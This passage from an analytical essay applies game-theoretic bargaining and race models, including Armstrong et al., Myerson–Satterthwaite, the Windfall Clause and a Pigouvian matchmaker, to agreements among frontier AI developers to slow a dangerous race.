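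The formulas in Finus and Pintassilgo's version show how an agreement fails. Suppose there are three countries, and each unit of pollution cut anywhere is worth 1 to the first, 2 to the second and 3 to the third. Cutting y units costs a country y²/2. If no country knows which of the three values is its own, each expects a unit to be worth 2. Together they would choose to cut 6 units each, and each would expect a payoff of 18. A country that stayed out would also expect 18, and the model assumes that an indifferent country joins.

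Once the countries know their positions, the one that values a unit at 1 would get nothing by joining and 10.5 by staying out. If it stays out, the country that values a unit at 2 gets 9.5 from an agreement with the third country and 10 without one. So the countries reach no agreement, and their payoffs add up to 29 instead of 54. The early agreement is possible only because the country with the least to gain commits before it learns its position.

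The benefit of negotiating early shrinks in larger groups. With four or more countries, Finus and Pintassilgo find that an agreement attracts three members if countries join before they learn and two if they join afterwards. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita also extends Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and finds that the timing makes no significant difference. With five or six frontier developers, negotiating before anyone knows who will lead would probably not be enough on its own to bring them all in.

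Uncertainty about costs can help developers agree, as uncertainty about who will lead can, but it also makes the agreement less efficient. Suppose that a rule is worth 10 to each of three developers, and that complying will cost one of them 3, another 6 and the last 15. If they know which cost each will bear, the last one refuses. If they don't, each expects a cost of 8 and a net gain of 2, so all three sign. But developers that knew their costs could give more of the work to whichever could do it at the lowest cost.

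Finus and Pintassilgo find that, without side payments, countries in this position do best if they decide whether to join before they learn their costs, and decide how much each will do afterward. For developers, this would mean first signing a commitment to audits and safety research, then dividing the work under a procedure they had already accepted. The procedure would need to limit how much work any one developer could be given, or a developer's share might outweigh the benefit it got from the rule.

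### Not knowing where the danger starts

Learning how dangerous the race is can lead to an agreement that would otherwise fail. A, knowing that it leads, refuses the equalising rule at a 30 percent chance of catastrophe but would accept it at 40 percent. Suppose its 30 percent estimate is the average of two equally likely figures, 15 percent and 45 percent. If research shows that the true figure is 45 percent, A signs. If it shows 15 percent, A refuses, as it would have done anyway. Finus and Pintassilgo's results agree with this in one respect. When countries are unsure how much all of them would gain from lower pollution, learning the answer raises their total payoff and does not reduce the number that join the agreement.

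People in an experiment about a shared danger acted very differently depending on whether they were unsure how bad a disaster would be or unsure what would set it off. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 10 chips at €0.10 and another 10 at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If a group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding. Some groups knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, some knew only that the number of chips needed to avoid it would be between 100 and 200, and some were given only a range for both.

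| What the group knew exactly | Average pledge per student | Average total bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold and loss | 14.7 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| Threshold only | 14.4 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| Loss only | 15.8 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 15.5 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Students who didn't know the threshold pledged slightly more than the others but bought about half as many chips, because they had less incentive to buy. If the threshold is exactly 150 and everyone else buys 15 chips, a student who leaves out the five expensive ones saves €5 but brings on a loss of €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of the loss by only one percentage point. That chip costs €1 and is worth €0.20 to the buyer (€0.15 from the lower risk and the €0.05 that every chip pays), though it is worth €2 to the group as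 a whole. The game is therefore something like a stag hunt when the threshold is known and a prisoner's dilemma when it isn't.

By the same arithmetic, a student should still buy the last expensive chip if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg tested a dividing line like this in a second experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Cooperation can work even if scientists cannot locate a danger exactly, but narrowing the range from very wide to fairly wide may change nothing.

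Frontier developers are far from knowing where the danger starts, and unlike the students, they have no agreed probabilities. In another experiment, *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered particularly when players did not know the odds. Groups did better when members showed early that they were willing to contribute and shared the burden equally.

Developers could agree on a definite limit, such as a level of pretraining loss, even though nobody knows where the real danger begins. That would make breaches easier to detect. But unlike the students who knew the threshold, a developer would not cause a catastrophe by going slightly past the agreed limit, so it would need some other reason to stop, such as a penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg's students had no penalties and bought their chips only once, so their failure is evidence about unenforced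 promises, and a pact with inspections could do better.

Two other findings are more hopeful. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews such experiments and reports that people cooperate more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is none. *International environmental agreements under endogenous uncertainty* (Nkuiya, Marrouch and Bahel, 2014) finds that uncertainty may increase participation when countries' own pollution affects the chance of a sudden rise in damage. In some cases all the countries cooperate, which never happens in the model without this kind of uncertainty. AI developers are in a similar position, since their own work creates the danger.

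### Signing first and measuring later

If the veil helps, developers should negotiate early or let a rule start late. Suppose a leader has an 80 percent chance of still leading in six months, each of the other two developers has a 10 percent chance of overtaking it, and the same odds apply to whoever is leading then over the next six months. The leader would refuse an equalising rule that started in six months, because 80 percent is above the 68 percent limit. It would accept one that started in a year, because its chance of leading then is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 66 percent.

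But it would gain less than 0.5, and the developers would keep racing until the rule took effect. If the delay meant the rule could cut the chance of catastrophe only to 12 percent instead of 10, the leader would refuse again. A distant start date also gives every developer a reason to rush before it arrives. A delay long enough that no one can predict who will lead may therefore eliminate most of the reduction in risk that the rule was meant to achieve.

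Early rules tend to be vague too. Before developers know which methods will produce the strongest models, they cannot write a precise limit on them. A cap on training compute, for example, would have looked more complete before companies learned to get better results by using more compute to run their models. Before they know who will lead, developers can sign a broad promise not to build dangerous systems, but they will argue about what it means once each knows which interpretation would hurt it.

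Developers could reduce this problem by choosing an arbitrator before positions become clear, and by agreeing on a formula instead of a fixed number. For example, they might agree that whichever company has the most capable model on a certain date must hold it back until a named body approves its safety case. This specifies the procedure without identifying the company in advance. The Windfall Clause, a proposed promise to share extraordinary profits from AI, relies on the same timing, since a company would make the promise before knowing whether it would earn such profits.

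The order of signing and measuring matters for the same reason. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed common limits that would require developers to compare pretraining losses or similar measurements. If they did so before signing, they would find out who was closest to the limit, and that developer might refuse to sign. If they agreed on the formula first, they would use the measurements only to apply it.

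Measuring first could still make sense if the developers are overconfident. If all three give themselves a 70 percent chance of leading, a fair comparison that showed them to be nearly level could bring every estimate below the limit. A comparison that showed one with a large and lasting lead would leave one objector instead of three. An outside body could test the models and publish only whether they were close, which would correct the overconfidence without naming the leader. But each developer can also test its own unreleased models in private. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were already using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software bugs before its public release. A company with such a model may know it is ahead while its rivals still think anyone could be.

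## Bargaining when each developer knows only its own capabilities

A developer testing a strong unreleased model has private information. It may know how good the model is and how much a proposed rule would hurt it, while its rivals have to guess. When each developer knows only its own position, anything it tells the others could be an attempt to get better terms. Developers that sign before anyone knows who will lead don't have this problem, because they can all judge a rule by the same odds and have nothing to hide.

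### One offer and two possible losses

In the race between A, B and C, the equalising rule leaves A worse off by 6 and B and C better off by a combined 26, so B and C can pay A enough to accept it. Suppose A may also have a finished model that nobody outside the company has seen. If it does, the rule would delay the model's release and A would lose another 14. A's loss is therefore either 6 or 20. A knows which, but B and C think the two are equally likely, and they can make A only one offer.

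If B and C offer 20, A accepts whether or not it has a hidden model, and they keep 6. If they offer 6, A accepts only if it has no hidden model, so they keep 20 half the time and get nothing otherwise, an average of 10. They therefore offer 6, and the rule fails half the time, even though it would always have raised the total. They would offer 20 only if they thought the chance of a hidden model was above 70 percent.

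A cannot solve this by telling B and C about the model, because a leader without a hidden model would also claim a loss of 20, to collect an extra 14.

The result also depends on how the hidden model affects A. Suppose it raises A's chance of winning without a rule from 60 to 80 percent, rather than costing A money when the rule delays it. If the rule still brings A down to 40 percent, A again loses 20. But B and C, whose combined chance of winning without a rule is now only 20 percent, gain 40 from the rule instead of 26. Offering A 20 leaves them with 6 if A has no hidden model and 20 if it does. That averages 13, more than the 10 they expect from offering 6, so they offer 20 and the rule always passes. A secret lead may therefore be less of an obstacle than a secret cost, provided that the rivals realise how much a rule is worth to them when the leader is far ahead.

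B and C may also find it hard to stop at one offer. If A turns down 6, they will suspect that it has a hidden model and be tempted to offer 20. A leader without a hidden model can foresee this and turn down 6 as well. Cramton (1984), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, studies talks in which neither side can commit and both are unsure whether a deal is worth making. The two sides must communicate some of their private information before they can agree. A can show that its loss is large by holding out longer than a leader with a small loss would, but in an AI race the developers keep adding to the danger while A holds out.

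### When no bargaining procedure is good enough

A mediator could get the rule adopted by fixing the payment at 23 in advance. A would accept whichever loss it faced, and B and C would keep 3. This works because everybody knows that the rule is worth more to B and C than A could lose from it. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when this is uncertain, there may be no solution of this kind.

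The theorem concerns a seller and a buyer. Here A sells its consent, and B and C together are the buyer. Each side privately knows how much it values that consent, and neither value gives any information about the other. Each value can lie anywhere within a range, and the two ranges overlap, so a deal may or may not be worth making. Both sides care only about their average gain, either can walk away, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a deal in every case where the buyer values A's consent more than A does.

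The difficulty is that the developers have reason to report their gains and losses honestly only if an outsider contributes money. Suppose A's loss is 10 and the others' gain is 30. A has a reason to exaggerate its loss unless it receives 30, the largest loss it could claim without preventing the deal. B and C have a reason to understate their gain unless they pay only 10, the smallest gain they could claim without preventing it. An outsider would have to supply the remaining 20. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure removes the need for outside money.

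The theorem still allows a lot of agreement. Suppose A's loss and the others' gain are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 40, so that a rule is worth adopting half the time. Myerson and Satterthwaite's solution for a case like this implies that the best procedure produces a deal only when the gain exceeds the loss by at least 10, which happens 28 percent of the time. But those deals capture 84 percent of the possible benefit, because the deals that fail are the ones worth least. Private information is therefore more likely to block rules with a small net benefit than rules with a large one.

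### More developers, more vetoes

Adding parties makes efficient agreement harder. Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a proposal that every party must approve, when each party privately knows what the proposal is worth to it. If these values are independent, the probability that the group adopts an efficient proposal goes to zero as the group grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that the proposal is efficient.

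Suppose, for example, that a government fund wants every developer to accept a rule, and that each developer's loss is 6 or 20 with equal chance. The fund can spend an average of 15 per developer, which is what the rule is worth to everyone else. It can't afford to pay each developer 20, and if it offers each 6, a single developer with a large loss will block the rule. The fund does better to ask all the developers about their losses and drop the rule if too many claim a large one. A developer that exaggerates then risks losing its payment. The table shows the best that any such scheme can achieve.

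| Developers | Chance that the rule is worth adopting | Highest possible chance of adopting it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 70% |
| 5 | 81% | 52% |
| 20 | 87% | 14% |

With two developers, a false claim is quite likely to block the rule. With 20 developers, a single false claim seldom changes the outcome. The fund therefore has to pay nearly 20 even to a developer that admits to a loss of 6, and it runs out of money.

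Companies in a cartel face a similar problem when they try to limit output. *Cartel Enforcement with Uncertainty About Costs* (Cramton and Palfrey, 1990) shows that a large cartel cannot achieve the monopoly outcome if each firm privately knows its own production cost. The cartel can achieve it if the agreement doesn't need every member's approval. The monopoly outcome is also possible when the firms are unsure about a cost they all share.

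Frontier developers meet only some of these conditions. There are only five or six of them, so Mailath and Postlewaite's result about large groups does not apply directly, although, judging by the table, even five can miss many good rules. Their private values are also not independent, because they buy similar chips, use similar methods and hire each other's staff. An outsider can therefore compare one company's claim about its costs with what the others report, which should make lying harder. Part of the cost is also common to all of them, such as how far a research limit would slow progress, while part is specific to each company, such as the value of a finished model that the rule would delay.

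The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply in two other cases. The first is when an outsider contributes money, as a government could. The second is when everyone knows that the rule is worth more than any plausible loss to the leader, which may be true if the danger is great enough. A fixed payment to the leader is then enough to secure agreement. The theorem is most relevant to developers that think the danger is moderate and suspect the leader of hiding something very valuable.

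### What a refusal tells the others

So far, we have assumed that a developer that refuses a rule just returns to its no-agreement baseline. But its refusal also gives the other developers information about it, which they may act on. In *Ratifiable Mechanisms* (1990), Cramton and Palfrey model a vote on a proposal that takes effect only if everyone approves. If one party vetoes it, they all go back to competing, but the others now have different beliefs about the party that vetoed.

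A firm with low production costs gains least from a cartel, so the others may take a veto as evidence of low costs. They then cut their own output because they expect the vetoing firm to produce a lot, and this raises that firm's profit. Low-cost firms may therefore veto a cartel that they would have joined if a veto revealed nothing about their costs. The signal is credible only if high-cost firms do not copy it. In Cramton and Palfrey's example, they do not, because they gain more from joining the cartel than from convincing the others that they have low costs.

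A veto can also hurt the party that casts it. Cramton and Palfrey describe a buyer and a seller who can go to arbitration if they fail to agree, but only if both consent to pay for it. If the buyer infers from the seller's refusal of a proposal that she values the object highly, he may decide that arbitration isn't worth the expense. The seller would then get nothing, which gives her more reason to accept the proposal.

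A frontier developer that refuses a speed rule could be in either position. Suppose A refuses the compromise between the equalising and proportional rules, which is worth 45 to it against a baseline of 42, and B and C conclude that A has a much stronger model in reserve. They might stop trying to catch up and move their staff to other products. If that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent and raises A's chance of winning from 60 to 65 percent, A expects 52 and is better off for having refused. But if B and C race harder and the chance of catastrophe rises to 40 percent, A expects only 36, no more than it would get under the equalising rule. A's decision depends on whether its rivals will think they can still catch up.

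### A race under three states of knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) addresses what rivals do when they learn how strong the leader is. It compares races in which developers know nothing about anyone's capability, know only their own, or know everyone's.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each of n developers has a capability x that is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to µ. Each chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is x − s, because precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner builds its AI successfully with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is called "enmity". When e is 1, a developer considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than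 cutting corners does.

Suppose nobody knows any developer's capability, so all choose the same safety level s. A developer that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the developer already had a 1/n chance of winning and would now be less safe if it won, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), and no developer then wants to change its safety. The table gives the results for all three conditions, where Δ is the gap between the two most capable developers.

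| Developers know | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster, small µ | Chance of disaster, larger µ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en) | 0 |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e (winner) | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

Safety can never exceed 1. The last column applies once µ reaches en in the first row, en − e + 1 in the second and e in the third. With some numbers put in, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

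| Developers | e | µ | Know nothing | Know their own | Know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Disaster is never more likely when developers know nothing about anyone's capability than when they know only their own or everyone's. But companies that test their own models cannot be that ignorant, so the practical choice is between the other two conditions. When developers know only their own capability, the weak ones take risks to make up for being behind, and a reckless winner is likely only if all of them are weak. When they know everyone's capability, the danger comes from a close contest. At an e of 1, a leader that is 1 or more ahead takes no risk, but a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety of 0.2, which means an 80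 percent chance of disaster.

For two developers, the formulas also show when publishing everyone's capability makes the race more dangerous. If e is no more than about 0.62, publication raises the risk when µ is above

[(1 + e)² + e²]/(3e)

and lowers it when µ is below that. At an e of 0.5, the dividing line is a µ of 1.67. It falls to about 1.44 at an e of 0.9, and at an e of 1 publication never makes the race safer. So publication is most likely to help when developers do not much mind losing and can gain a lot by cutting corners.

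### When a small lead decides the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the higher score always wins, even if it is higher by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax this assumption for a race between two states. A state with score k₁ beats one with score k₂ with probability

exp(mk₁)/[exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the model turns into Armstrong and colleagues' version. (Emery-Xu and colleagues use it to derive the dividing line above, but print a cube where Armstrong and colleagues' equations give a square.)

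Ignorance of all capabilities is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but the comparison between private and common knowledge now depends on m as well. When µ is 1.44 and e is 0.9, for example, common knowledge is safer if m is below about 6, and private knowledge is safer above that. When m is low, cutting corners only slightly raises the chance of winning, even for a state that knows its rival is close, so knowing this does less harm. States that learn they are far apart still compete less. At the extreme where the higher score always wins, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of 49.5 percent under both private and common knowledge for this µ and e, so the case for secrecy is not overwhelming even there.

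Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the argument with two Cold War cases. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Secrecy made the race worse, because the United States could not check the boast, believed that it was far behind and built missiles quickly. In 1961, it learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of the first Sputnik satellite, also in 1957, had a similar effect on the race, because it showed the world what Soviet rockets could do and the United States was close enough to respond within four months. Both cases fit the model, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it, so they do not test it.

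They advise openness in early or uncertain research and secrecy near the finish, when small leads decide the outcome. It is hard to say which situation frontier AI is in. In Gan's model of three developers, arriving a month late lowers a developer's chance of winning by less than two percentage points, which suggests that openness would be fairly safe. But if AI systems come to do most AI research, a lead of a few weeks might grow until nobody could close it. Developers that want to compare their capabilities should therefore probably do so soon.

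Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a case where the loser's tests add to the danger, which is closer to AI developers' situation. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because some of the benefit goes to its rival. If both states matter equally, e is 1 and neither state knows its own capability or its rival's, each chooses half as much safety as before, unless safety was already at its maximum.

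### Evaluators and neutral parties

None of these race models includes an agreement. They show what might happen if developers reveal their capabilities and then fail to agree, which is a risk whenever developers share information to make bargaining easier.

An independent evaluator could examine A's unreleased models and tell B and C whether A's loss is 6 or 20. B and C would then offer that amount, so the rule would always pass and they would keep 13 on average instead of 10. If the evaluator is right only 80 percent of the time, they still offer whatever loss it reports, and the rule passes 90 percent of the time. If it is right less than 70 percent of the time, they offer 6 regardless of its report, as they would without an evaluator. Testing can confirm that a hidden model exists, but A's loss also depends on customers and contracts, so an evaluator may need to read A's accounts too.

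A would have to let the evaluator in. If A really has a hidden model, it has good reason to prove it, so if it keeps the evaluator out, B and C can infer that it probably doesn't have one. The option of proof may therefore reveal whether A's loss is small or large. However, B and C also learn how strong A is, and if the talks then collapse, they may find that they are close enough to A to race harder.

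Developers could avoid part of this problem by each showing its models and costs only to a neutral party, which would tell the others only whether the rule was acceptable and what payment it required. Embedded evaluators, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, could do this if their contracts allowed them to report only those conclusions.

Some information still gets out. If the payment depends on A's loss, B and C can work out the loss from the payment, and if the neutral party announces that there is no deal, they can guess that the loss was large. A payment fixed in advance reveals nothing, but it works only if everyone knows that the rule's benefits exceed the largest loss it could cause. Confidentiality also doesn't make A honest, and a neutral party that cannot verify A's claims faces the same limits as any other bargaining procedure. Announcing that the developers are nearly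 level might cure their overconfidence, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model the same news makes developers cut corners. It would be safer to announce it after they had signed.

Neutral parties are probably more useful for checking compliance. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* describes it as conventional wisdom among economists that cartels collude more easily when members can see one another's prices and sales. Fudenberg and Koh likewise find that pacing is harder to sustain when developers can hide new capabilities until deployment. But to keep an agreement going, B and C need to know only whether A has crossed the agreed limit, not how strong A's model is. An inspector can tell them whether A has crossed it without revealing any technical secrets. Developers would still have to trust the inspector not to leak those secrets, which matters most to the leader.

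### Menus and early signatures

B and C could also let A choose between versions of the rule. Suppose the strict version costs A 6 or 20 and gives B and C 26, as before. A milder version with a shorter delay costs A 2 without a hidden model and 8 with one, and gives B and C 18. B and C offer A the strict version with a payment of 12, or the milder one with a payment of 8.

| | Strict version, payment 12 | Milder version, payment 8 |
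|---|---|---|
| A without a hidden model | gains 6 | gains 6 |
| A with a hidden model | loses 8 | breaks even |
| B and C | keep 14 | keep 10 |

If B and C raise the first payment slightly, A picks the strict version when it has no hidden model and the milder one when it does. B and C keep 12 on average, more than the 10 they expect from offering 6 for the strict version alone, and A always agrees to one of the two versions. A's choice reveals whether it has a hidden model, but only as it signs, so it can't lose the deal by revealing this.

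This menu works because the milder version keeps most of the benefit while imposing much less than half the cost on a leader with a hidden model. If halving the delay halved both the costs and the benefits, B and C could do no better than 8 with a menu and would go back to offering 6. Negotiators should therefore look for versions that spare the leader its largest private cost, perhaps by exempting models that have already finished training. Such an exemption can be dangerous if the finished model is the source of the risk, and it might lead some developers to rush to finish models before the rule took effect.

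The developers can sign a deal before A learns its own loss. If A also thinks that 6 and 20 are equally likely, it expects to lose 13, so B and C can offer 13. A accepts, the rule always passes, and B and C keep 13. Nobody reveals anything by signing. The measurements come later, and the contract determines whether they go to a neutral party or to everyone. If A then finds that its loss is 20, the deal leaves it 7 worse off, so the penalty for leaving has to be more than 7.

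Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a different conclusion about timing. They add a Windfall Clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model, requiring the winner to donate part of the prize to good causes. Winning is then worth less, so developers cut fewer corners. They compare a clause that developers sign before they know any capabilities, including their own, with one they sign after they know everyone's. In an example with two developers, a µ of 2 and an e of 0.5, both would sign an early clause strong enough to remove the risk if they valued a donated dollar at about 60 cents or more. For a late clause, the paper's formulas imply an average threshold of about 41 cents, so the late clause is easier to accept. At high levels of enmity, the early clause can be easier to accept.

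The profit-sharing clause works even when signed late because it leaves the leader in front. When a rival is close, the leader has to take serious risks to win, and it may gladly give up part of the prize to avoid them. The equalising rule narrows the lead, so the case for signing it early still holds, but promises to share profits could wait.

Bova and colleagues leave out the case in which each developer knows only its own capability, because a pledge would then send a signal about that capability. Frontier developers are in this position now. If a company eagerly promises to give away most of a future windfall, its rivals and investors may conclude that it does not expect to win one. Even a well-meaning company therefore has a reason to wait for the others to promise first.

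## Paying the developers who would lose

If a rule raises the developers' combined payoff, those that gain can pay those that lose to accept it. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people in this position will bargain to reach the better outcome, provided that bargaining costs little and the law is clear about who may do what. In the race between A, B and C, the equalising rule lowers A's payoff by 6 and raises the combined payoff of B and C by 26, so any payment from B and C to A between 6 and 26 makes both sides better off.

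Coase argued that the law determines who pays whom, but that the parties reach the better outcome either way. A can ask for money because it is free to race. If the law required A to get permission from B and C, A would have to offer them at least 26 for a freedom worth 6 to it, so the rule would stand and A would get nothing. If A expects such a law, it should settle for less.

The argument requires someone to know roughly what A would lose, which is hard if A may have a hidden model. It also requires a court or another authority to enforce the deal, because A could take the money and keep racing. And it works best with few parties, because each one that gains would rather have another pay. This problem arises even between B and C, which gain 10.5 and 15.5 from the rule, because either could afford to pay A the 6 alone. The public also gains from a safer race, so a government could pay instead.

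B and C may also not have 6 to spend today, because these payoffs are only chances at a prize that nobody has won yet. They could instead each promise A 12 percent of the prize if they win it. Under the rule, one of them wins safely 54 percent of the time, so the promises are worth 6.5 to A. B then expects 27.7 and C expects 19.8, still well above their baselines of 21 and 7. But A would have to collect from a company that had just won the race, and Bova and colleagues warn that such a company may be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings.

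### What developers could pay with

Cash is the easiest payment to fit to a loss. It also gives the leader money for chips and researchers, which it could use to race again once the rule ended. B and C would do better to pay in instalments that stop if A breaks the rule, because A then has something to lose by cheating. (Competition law may forbid rivals to pay each other for holding back, whatever they pay with.)

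Shares in B and C would give A a claim on the prize before anyone has won it. A would also be less desperate to win, since it would earn something from a rival's success. But a company that owns part of its competitors has less reason to compete with them on price, and as a shareholder it may learn things they would rather keep secret.

Lending compute can be a cheap way to pay a developer. Under a cap on training compute, B may own chips that it cannot use for training, while A has more customers than it can serve. Lending A the chips costs B little and brings A revenue immediately. But A could use the chips for secret research, so B needs some way to check what A runs on them.

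A licence to use another developer's model is more useful as payment to a follower than to the leader. A follower that expected to overtake the leader may be stuck in second place under a long share limit, and a licence would at least give it a better product to sell. However, the follower could train its own model on the licensed model's answers and catch up faster than the rule was meant to allow. It would also depend on a rival that might later withdraw the licence.

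Exemptions and longer deadlines require no money, but they can leave some danger in place. A developer still below Fudenberg and Koh's safety threshold can safely have more time, but giving the leader more time would exempt the most dangerous models. Lighter rules for small developers also give a growing company a reason to stay just below the limit, or to split its work between two companies.

### Getting paid for being dangerous

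All these payments reward a developer for having a strong position when the talks begin. Suppose A could spend 5 on a faster training run. Without a rule, the run would raise A's chance of winning from 60 to 70 percent and the chance of catastrophe from 30 to 35 percent. A's expected payoff would rise by only 3.5, from 42 to 45.5, so the run would not be worth the money.

Now suppose A expects a deal that gives it its baseline plus half of what the rule adds to the developers' total. Without the training run, A gets 42 + 10 = 52. With it, the total without a rule falls from 70 to 65, so the rule adds 25 instead of 20, and A gets 45.5 + 12.5 = 58. The run is now worth buying, so A would spend money to make the race more dangerous in order to have its rivals pay it more to slow down.

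A company outside the race could do the same by starting a frontier project in the hope of being paid to stop. Negotiators could discourage both by basing payments on what each developer had on a date before the talks were announced. But if A had made real progress since that date, the payment would not cover its loss and it might refuse.

### Sharing the prize in advance

O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the best-known promise of this kind in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). AI companies would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any "extremely large profits", meaning profits they could not earn without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly. The clause would narrow the gap between winning and losing the race, though it would not compensate the companies that lose.

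Bova and colleagues work out the effect on safety in Armstrong and colleagues' race. When everyone knows everyone's capability there, the winner's safety is its lead divided by its enmity, e. Let τ be the share of the prize that every developer pledges, and d how bad it is for the money to go to good causes, on the same scale as e. If d is 0.4, a donated dollar is worth 60 cents to the developer. With safety s, the payoffs are

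(1 − τd)s for the winner

[1 − τd − (1 − τ)e]s for a loser

The pledge therefore reduces the effective enmity to

e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd)

and the winner's safety is its lead divided by this smaller number. The table gives the results for a leader that is 0.2 ahead, with an e of 0.5 and a d of 0.4. The payoffs include what the developers think the donation is worth.

| Share pledged | Winner's safety | Winner expects | Loser expects |
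|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 64% | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 71% | 100% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The leader does best by pledging 71 percent of the prize, the smallest share that makes the leader completely safe. Without a pledge, it keeps the whole prize but has a 60 percent chance of destroying the prize. The clause is more attractive when the race is more dangerous. With the same e and a µ of 2, a developer must value a donated dollar at about 60 cents for an early clause to be worthwhile if there are two developers, but only about 33 cents if there are five, because each of the five expects so little from the race.

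Bova and colleagues conclude that developers would rarely want to leave the clause after learning each other's capabilities, but under their payoffs a leader that is well ahead has a reason to leave. It would be fairly safe anyway, and the clause makes it give up part of the prize for little or nothing. If a donated dollar is worth 60 cents and two developers have pledged everything, the leader would rather have no clause whenever its lead is above 0.3. With a µ of 2, that happens 72 percent of the time with two developers and 44 percent with five. The average threshold of 41 cents for signing late has the same weakness, because it counts leaders that are already completely safe and would not gain from any pledge. An early clause therefore needs a penalty for leaving, as the equalising rule does.

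A company that cares only about profit puts no value on donations, but the winner could pay the loser instead. Suppose two developers compete, e is 1 and the leader is 0.2 ahead. Without a payment, the leader chooses 20 percent safety and expects 0.20, while its rival expects nothing. If the winner must give the loser 44 percent of the prize, Armstrong and colleagues' equations imply that the leader chooses complete safety and expects 0.56, while its rival expects 0.44. A payment of 25 percent raises safety only to 30 percent, and the leader expects 0.225.

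Developers could also combine a pledge with a speed rule. If A, B and C adopt the equalising rule and pledge half the prize to causes that they value at 60 cents on the dollar, A expects 0.9 × (0.4 × 50 + 30) = 45. This is above its baseline of 42, so A would sign without payment from B or C. This requires A to value the donation just as much when another developer wins and makes it.

### A fee for working together

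*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes funding safety work from what developers gain by cooperating. A Pigouvian tax charges people for the harm their activity does to others. A neutral matchmaker would pair developers that could profit by sharing compute, data or research results, and charge each pair a fee. It would spend the fees on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, and would not pay anyone to slow down.

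If the two developers are worth V₁ and V₂, a deal adds (k − 1)(V₁ + V₂) to their combined value, and they share the increase equally. Each therefore gains

½[(k − 1)(V₁ + V₂) − fee]

Without the matchmaker, the two developers would save the fee but pay for their own search, contracts and inspections. Suppose they are worth 100 and 60 and k is 1.05, so a deal adds 8 to their combined worth. If arranging it themselves would cost 10, they won't make the deal on their own. If the matchmaker charges 6, they can split the remaining 2 and gain 1 each.

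The fee is meant to equal the expected damage from bringing advanced AI forward. Kapelko's formula is

fee = λe^(−λT) × D × 2(k − 1)/γ

where λ is the rate at which safety research succeeds, T is the number of years it has before deployment, D is the damage from a catastrophe and γ is the yearly growth rate of the developers' value. The last factor is the number of years by which the deal brings deployment forward. With λ = 0.1, T = 5 and γ = 0.5, the deal brings it forward by 0.2 years and lowers the chance of a safe deployment by 1.2 percentage points. If D is 500, the fee is about 6.

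If D is 1,000, the fee is 12, which is more than the deal is worth, so the developers make no deal and the matchmaker collects nothing. Making cooperation more productive doesn't help, because k − 1 multiplies both the gain and the fee. With these numbers, no deal can cover its fee once the damage exceeds about four times the two developers' combined value. Kapelko expects large labs to gain far more than any reasonable fee, but the damage from a catastrophe could easily be many times what the labs are worth. A matchmaker that charged less than the formula would help developers go faster without covering the added danger.

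Kapelko also expects the fee to rise as developers become more valuable, so that the fund keeps up with the race. But the formula as printed does not include developers' value, and faster growth lowers the fee.

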